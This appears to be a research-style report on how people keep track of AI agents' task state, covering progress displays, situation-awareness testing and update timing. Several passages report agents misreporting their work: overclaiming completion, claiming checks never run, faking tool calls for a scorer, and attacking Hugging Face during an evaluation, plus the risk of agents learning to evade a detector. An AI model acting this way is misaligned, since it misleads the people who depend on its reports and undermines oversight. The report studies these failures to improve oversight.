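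OpenAI tried to correct o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs in OverclaimBench. The rate might have been higher without the training, and learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach an agent to admit that it stopped partway through a possible one.

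### Evidence the agent doesn't write

One remedy is to take the status from the environment. For example, the harness can read the number of converted files from the database. Wang and colleagues recommend checking an agent's progress reports against independent evidence of the task's state where such evidence exists. But somebody has to write the check for each kind of task and decide what counts as finished, which is hard for open-ended work.

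A second remedy is to require the agent to attach evidence to its claims. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of completion should state which version of the work it covers, under what conditions the agent checked that work, which record supports the claim, and what the agent hasn't verified. The agent converting spreadsheets might write, "The totals match for files 1 to 30, and the comparison is in the attached log. I haven't compared files 31 to 40." A reader can check this quickly, and an agent that never made a comparison has no log to attach. The reader still has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The "All clean" line, for example, didn't support the agent's claim. Yang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether such reports lead people to make better decisions.

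The third is to have something else check the report. Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, that uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and compare each one with the trace. Their taxonomy of errors guides what it looks for. They compared it with the same model given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims:

| | Share of alarms that were right | Share of unfaithful claims found |
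|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Astra with a simple request | 78.8% | 59.7% |

The published scores imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims in this comparison were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught roughly 420 of these, missed about 60 and raised about 40 false alarms. Of the claims it let through, 3.3% were unfaithful. Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained to satisfy such a detector might learn to evade it instead of reporting more accurately.

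A detector that reads the trace also depends on the trace being genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Some of those agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The harness should therefore record the trace somewhere the agent can't alter it.

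The three remedies catch different errors in the spreadsheet job:

| Error | Status from the environment | Evidence attached to claims | Checking against the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script silently skips six files | Caught, if the check compares the folder with the database | Caught only if the evidence lists the files | Often missed, because the log may have no entry for them |
| The agent claims to have compared ten totals that it never compared | Missed if the totals happen to match | Caught, because there is no record to attach | Caught |
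| The agent leaves out last year's files because it misunderstood the request | Missed if the check uses the agent's own list of files | Caught if the agent has to state which files it covered | Caught if the checker also reads the original request |

Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on the claims that determine what they accept, deploy or build on, so the colleague doesn't need to apply all three to every sentence the agent writes. At 15:00, the claim to check is that the totals match. Before she calls in her testers, she can query the harness for the number of files in the database and compare a few of the totals herself, starting with the largest files.

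## What the person comes to know: attention, detail and display

Suppose the agent's reports are honest and every signal reaches the colleague's screen. At 14:30 the screen shows "36 of 40 files converted, 50% of rows". She is on the phone, glances at it and notices only the first number. She tells her testers to come at 15:00, just as she did when she had no way of knowing about the four large files. She still doesn't know the state of the job, even though the information was in front of her this time.

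### Seeing, understanding and looking ahead

Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection) help to locate her mistake, because she can go wrong at any of them.

| Level | What she needs to know at 14:30 | How she might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The agent has converted 36 files and half the rows | She misses the second number |
| Comprehension | The last four files hold half the data, and the agent hasn't checked any totals | She sees both numbers but takes "36 of 40" to mean nearly finished |
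| Projection | The database will be ready at about 19:00 | She allows 90 minutes for the other rows, forgets the checking and expects it at 16:00 |

Larger type might prevent the first mistake, but it wouldn't prevent the other two. If the display shows "ready at about 19:00", she doesn't have to combine the numbers herself. But she then depends on the forecast, and she won't notice that it has become unrealistic unless she knows what it assumes.

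### Interrupting and asking

People can say they feel well informed when they aren't, as the colleague would have at 14:30, so asking them what is happening is a more direct test of a display. Endsley developed a method for doing this with pilots and other operators, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). A researcher freezes a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the screens, and asks what is happening and what will happen next. The researcher then scores the answers against the simulator's record of the true situation. Verhagen and colleagues similarly paused their simulated rescues to ask people about the robot.

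The method also gives a practical test of observability. The researcher lets the colleague get on with her own work, interrupts her without warning, hides the agent's display, and asks what the agent is doing, how far along it is and what comes next. The agent can keep running if the harness saves a copy of the environment state at the moment of the interruption.

| Question | Her answer at 14:30 | Environment state | Score |
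|---|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | Converting files | Converting file 37 | Right |
| How far along is it? | Almost finished | A quarter of the work done, 4.5 hours left | Wrong |
| What comes next? | The switch-over | Comparing the totals | Wrong |

The researcher can only score a forecast properly after the job ends, by comparing it with the actual finishing time. Comparing the person's answers with the agent's latest report also helps to locate errors. If the report was right and she was wrong, the fault lies in the display or in how she read it. If she accurately repeated a false report, the display conveyed it correctly and the error was in the report.

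Interruptions at random times would make a poor display look good. If an agent is blocked for 5% of its run, someone who always answers "working" will be right 95% of the time while missing every case where she should act. The researcher should interrupt equally often in each state that calls for a different decision. If the only such states are "working" and "blocked", the same person would then score 50%.

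A second group should do the same job without the display, because people can guess a lot without one, as participants with the silent robot did in Verhagen and colleagues' rescue task. The scoring should also separate "I don't know" from a wrong answer, because if the colleague realizes she doesn't know, she can check before calling her testers.

The questions can change what people do. After the first interruption, she may start watching for whatever the researcher asked about. Hiding the display also tests her memory, and a teammate doesn't need to remember a number she can look up in two seconds. A second version of the test could therefore leave the display on and time how long she takes to find the right answer. That version is enough when she knows she has a question, but if the agent has been waiting for her password since 14:00 and she doesn't suspect it, she has no reason to look.

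### Losing track while watching

A person can watch an agent closely and still fail such a test. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that click and type on websites as a person would. Fourteen employees of a technology company each had 30 minutes to design and try out an agent that ordered from a coffee chain. They watched it attentively, but seven lost track of whether it was running, had hit an error, had stopped, or was waiting for them.

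Seven participants also failed to recall the agent's actions accurately. One was surprised at the checkout to find four items in the cart instead of one. Participants had trouble following the agent's actions on the web page and its messages in a panel beside it at the same time. Seven of them paused the agent to catch up, and another watched only the page. One participant who saw the agent stay on a page could not tell whether it was still choosing an item or had already chosen one and was waiting for the page to load.

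The researchers observed these problems but did not systematically score what people knew, so "seven of fourteen" is not an error rate. The participants were designing the agent while they watched it, and some had chosen to hide its actions. Ordinary users would have less to do while watching, but they would probably also watch less carefully.

### Most people don't watch

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use agents at work in July and August 2025. The developers rarely monitored an agent while it ran, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. When they did look at a log, they skimmed it. They noticed trouble mainly through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with unusually many turns. They did most of their checking after the agent had finished.

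Monitoring so little may have been sensible, since the developers split their work into small tasks that the agents finished quickly. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was the main reason for it. Watching also had limited value when people couldn't use what they learned. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews also predate the longest agent runs of 2026, so people who delegate longer tasks may behave differently.

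*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) found that people didn't know how long an agent would take, so they either switched to something else and lost their focus, or stayed and felt they were wasting time. Eleven of the twelve participants switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Even a rough estimate of the time remaining would help people choose, because they could start another task if they expected to wait 20 minutes and stay if they expected to wait 30 seconds.

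A display that works only for someone who is watching it suits few of the people who depend on agents. Most readers have been doing something else, have forgotten part of what they knew, and want to know what has changed since they last looked.

### Coming back to a finished run

The best measurements so far come from people who examine a run after it has ended. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared an existing dashboard with their own display, which separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and files and draws a timeline of the run. Eight participants each examined two recorded runs, one in each display, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each, including what the agent had done, where its time had gone and which files it had produced.

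Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, or about 22 minutes instead of 35 for a full set of questions. Accuracy rose from 80% with the dashboard to 93% with AgentGUI, although a score of 50% on the dashboard contributed to the difference. Both displays contained the same categories of information, so the improvement came from how AgentGUI arranged it.

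This study is close to the version of the test that leaves the display on, because the researchers scored the answers against the record of the run. But they told participants where to find the relevant information, so the study measured how fast people could look things up, not whether they would have noticed a problem unprompted. The runs had already ended, so participants did not have to judge how much work remained.

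In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the harder problem facing a researcher who returns to a long investigation and has to work out which of the agent's decisions shaped the results. They first interviewed 12 people who use agents for research. One reported needing between half an hour and an hour to make sense of runs that had taken the agent only 5 to 30 minutes.

Atlas displays a run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Fourteen participants reviewed one run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat window and list of files. Their median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, and their median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a scale of 0 to 20. The ordinary log also recorded the directions the agent had ruled out, but participants often failed to find them there.

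Suh and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings don't show whether people judged the work more accurately. However, a participant who later used Atlas for their own research described a case in which it helped them do so. The agent's chat summary suggested that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

A third study, *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), turned finished runs into diagrams of the steps and the data that passed between them. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed runs that contained mistakes, some in the request and some by the agent. They understood the runs better and detected more errors with the diagram than without it. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, such as the diagram and the final output. Someone who relies only on a new display may lose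 that benefit.

### Does seeing more lead to better decisions?

Human-factors researchers have spent longer testing a broader question, whether people perform better when a machine reveals more of its workings. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) searched the literature on safety-critical work and found 17 suitable experiments among 1,575 articles. When people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it, transparency tended to improve their situation awareness and performance without adding to their workload.

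The results varied with the task, the kind of agent, and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display. The review's favourable conclusion covers experiments in which people answered a machine's proposals or gave it commands, but not those in which they only monitored it, which is the closest arrangement to the colleague's position for most of the afternoon. Just over half of the studies were military, and all appeared by the first days of 2021, so none involved the language-model agents of 2026.

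Two earlier reviews were more doubtful. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, one found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance and might increase workload. The evidence for extra workload, however, was pupil size in a single experiment. The other review called the evidence for the leading models of transparency incomplete or inconclusive. Each review covered only five experiments, two of which appeared in both.

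Later experiments have mostly been favourable. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and performance in collision avoidance, but not workload.

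*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested 131 students on a simulated military task. On each of 200 missions, a program recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles and was right 75% of the time. In one half of the experiment, the students saw how the program weighed the vehicles' abilities. In the other half, they also saw its calculations and the effects it expected from conditions such as rain. With the fuller display, they used its advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

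Some of the students also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. This made no overall difference. When the program's confidence was low, they rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice. An agent that adds "I'm fairly sure" to every status report may therefore change how often people believe it without helping them tell accurate reports from inaccurate ones.

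More information can also make people too willing to accept a system's advice. The 2024 article cites two earlier experiments in which transparency improved people's judgment overall but biased them towards accepting advice, and a third in which it made them worse at rejecting wrong advice. Accuracy and misplaced trust can rise together. Suppose a program gives 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right.

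| | Sparse display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 60 of 75 | 69 of 75 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 15 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Correct decisions in total | 75 | 81 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 10 | 13 |

With the fuller display, people make six more correct decisions but also follow three more wrong recommendations. They may be better off with the sparse display if following wrong advice does far more damage than rejecting right advice.

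Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed showed similar trust. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, even though an agent can list "compare all totals" in its plan and never compare them. They also judged the work partly by how good the plan looked.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about task state. Most varied how much of a machine's reasoning and forecasts people saw, and asked them to judge a recommendation within seconds or minutes. They give little reason to fear that a well-designed status display will overload people, but they don't show how much a colleague will know about a six-hour job that she checks four times.

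### When to send an update

The colleague can ask for information or have it sent to her automatically. If she has to ask, nobody interrupts her, and she gets the latest state when she needs it. But she has to remember to ask, and she will usually ask too late if something goes wrong unexpectedly. Automatic messages solve that problem, but each one disrupts her concentration a little.

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, participants wanted any help during a wait to stay in the background until they chose to use it, and one expected to resent being told what to do. They were talking about suggestions for using the time, and might feel differently about a message that the agent needs a password. Still, it seems reasonable to keep ordinary progress where the person can look it up, and to interrupt her only for something she can act on.

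How often the agent sends updates affects both how much time the colleague spends on them and how long a block goes unnoticed. As a rough example, suppose a job takes two hours, there is a 50% chance that the agent will get blocked once, at a random moment, and every minute until the colleague finds out is wasted. Reading an update and returning to her own work takes her a minute. If the agent sends one every 20 minutes, she spends six minutes per job on updates. A block goes unnoticed for ten minutes on average, but only half the jobs have one, so the average waste is five minutes per job.

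| When the agent sends a message | Reading | Delay | Total per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes | 24 min | 1.25 min | 25.25 min |
| Every 20 minutes | 6 min | 5 min | 11 min |
| Every 60 minutes | 2 min | 15 min | 17 min |
| Only when blocked, and it always notices | 0.5 min | 0 min | 0.5 min |
| Only when blocked, but it misses one block in five | 0.4 min | 6 min | 6.4 min |

In the last row, she discovers a missed block only when the two hours are up, on average an hour late. Reporting only exceptions still beats the best regular schedule in this example unless the agent misses more than about a third of its blocks. The calculation assumes that she has no other use for the updates and that each one would reveal the block. If she also needs to plan her testers' afternoon, a few regular reports are more useful than the table shows.

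An agent that reports only exceptions also needs to send a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still running. Otherwise, the person could take its silence after a crash to mean that the work is going well. She doesn't have to watch the heartbeat herself if her computer monitors it and alerts her only when it stops.

Users seem to want something between the two extremes. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, *Hedwig* (2026) found that 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, while two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Milestones suit a task with recognisable stages. In the spreadsheet job, she might get one message after the first file passes its check, one when conversion ends and one when the totals match. These messages arrive at irregular times, but each gives her information that might change her plans.

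An exceptions-only rule also depends on someone, or some program, recognising an exception. The harness can easily detect a failed login, but a questionable decision, such as leaving out last year's accounts, is harder to recognise. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find decisions that a user would want to verify. In one part of the benchmark, the models saw 100 real coding sessions, each cut off before the user objected to something. None of the eight models scored above about 0.52 out of 1 for identifying the decision, even with the evidence sorted for them. A colleague who hears only about the decisions that such a model flags would miss many that matter to her.

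### One agent or twenty

Updates that are tolerable from one agent become unmanageable from twenty. If each of twenty agents sends a message every 20 minutes, the colleague gets one a minute, and if each takes her a minute, she can do nothing else. Checking on the agents herself wouldn't be quicker. If she had three questions about each agent and each question took her 90 seconds, the average with AgentGUI, one round would take an hour and a half. Her questions would probably be easier than the ones in that study, but her first answers would be out of date by the end of the round.

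If the agents report only when they are blocked, and half of them get blocked once in two hours, she receives ten messages. At ten minutes each, these take up 100 of her 120 minutes, and some agents will have to wait for her because the messages don't arrive evenly. If each agent also sends one false alarm, she gets 30 messages, of which only one in three is real, and she may start to ignore them.

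Hospitals that monitor many patients' hearts from a central station have the same problem. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* describes screens that show dozens of measurements for several patients at once, which divides the staff's attention. An emergency with one patient can also occupy the staff so fully that nobody monitors the others. Similarly, if one of twenty agents has damaged a database, the person supervising them may not look at the other nineteen for half an hour.

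A display for twenty agents therefore needs to show her first where to look. It could show "17 working, 2 need you, 1 silent since 13:40" and put the agents that need her at the top, in order of how much harm each minute of waiting does. An agent that is blocked but whose work isn't needed until tomorrow can go below one that is still working but will miss a deadline in an hour. She no longer knows what each agent is doing, but she doesn't have to as long as she can quickly find out about the ones that matter.

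The summary shouldn't average progress across the agents. "The twenty jobs are 80% complete" could mean that every agent is on schedule, or that sixteen have finished and four haven't started. If the person's work depends on one of those four, the average would be misleading.

### When less display tells her more

Suppose the colleague has 20 seconds to look at a display and takes two seconds to read each item, so she can read ten. If the display has forty equally prominent items and she reads ten at random, she has a 25% chance of seeing the one that bears on her decision. If a designer cuts the display to ten items, the colleague will read them all. The shorter display is better for her as long as it has more than a 25% chance of including the item she needs.

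One participant in the study by Liang and colleagues built an agent that described each of its actions as fully as possible, then ran it and complained of "way too much text". Wu and colleagues cite another study in which developers found raw logs too wordy for diagnosing faults. That study's remedy was a layered display that first shows the overall plan and status, then lets the reader open individual actions.

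However, the evidence for removing information is weaker than the evidence for organising it. AgentGUI and Atlas both better organised what the older displays already contained. The transparency experiments mostly added information, and people usually did better with it. Those participants had a single task and a display designed for it, so they could read more than a colleague who is also on the phone.

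Other participants in the coffee experiment hid too much detail. One turned off previews of the agent's actions to avoid overload, then didn't notice that the agent had added four croissants to the cart. Another had the agent show only the names of its actions. When asked to recommend items with oat milk, the agent opened one menu category after another, and the participant couldn't tell from the names what its strategy was or whether it was working properly.

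Anyone who shortens a display has to decide in advance what the reader will need, and can't foresee everything. Putting details in a lower layer helps only if the reader has a reason to open it. If the top line shows "28 of 28 files converted", the colleague has no reason to look for the twelve files the agent left out, even though they are listed one click away. "28 converted, 12 left out" is only slightly longer, and it gives her a reason to click.
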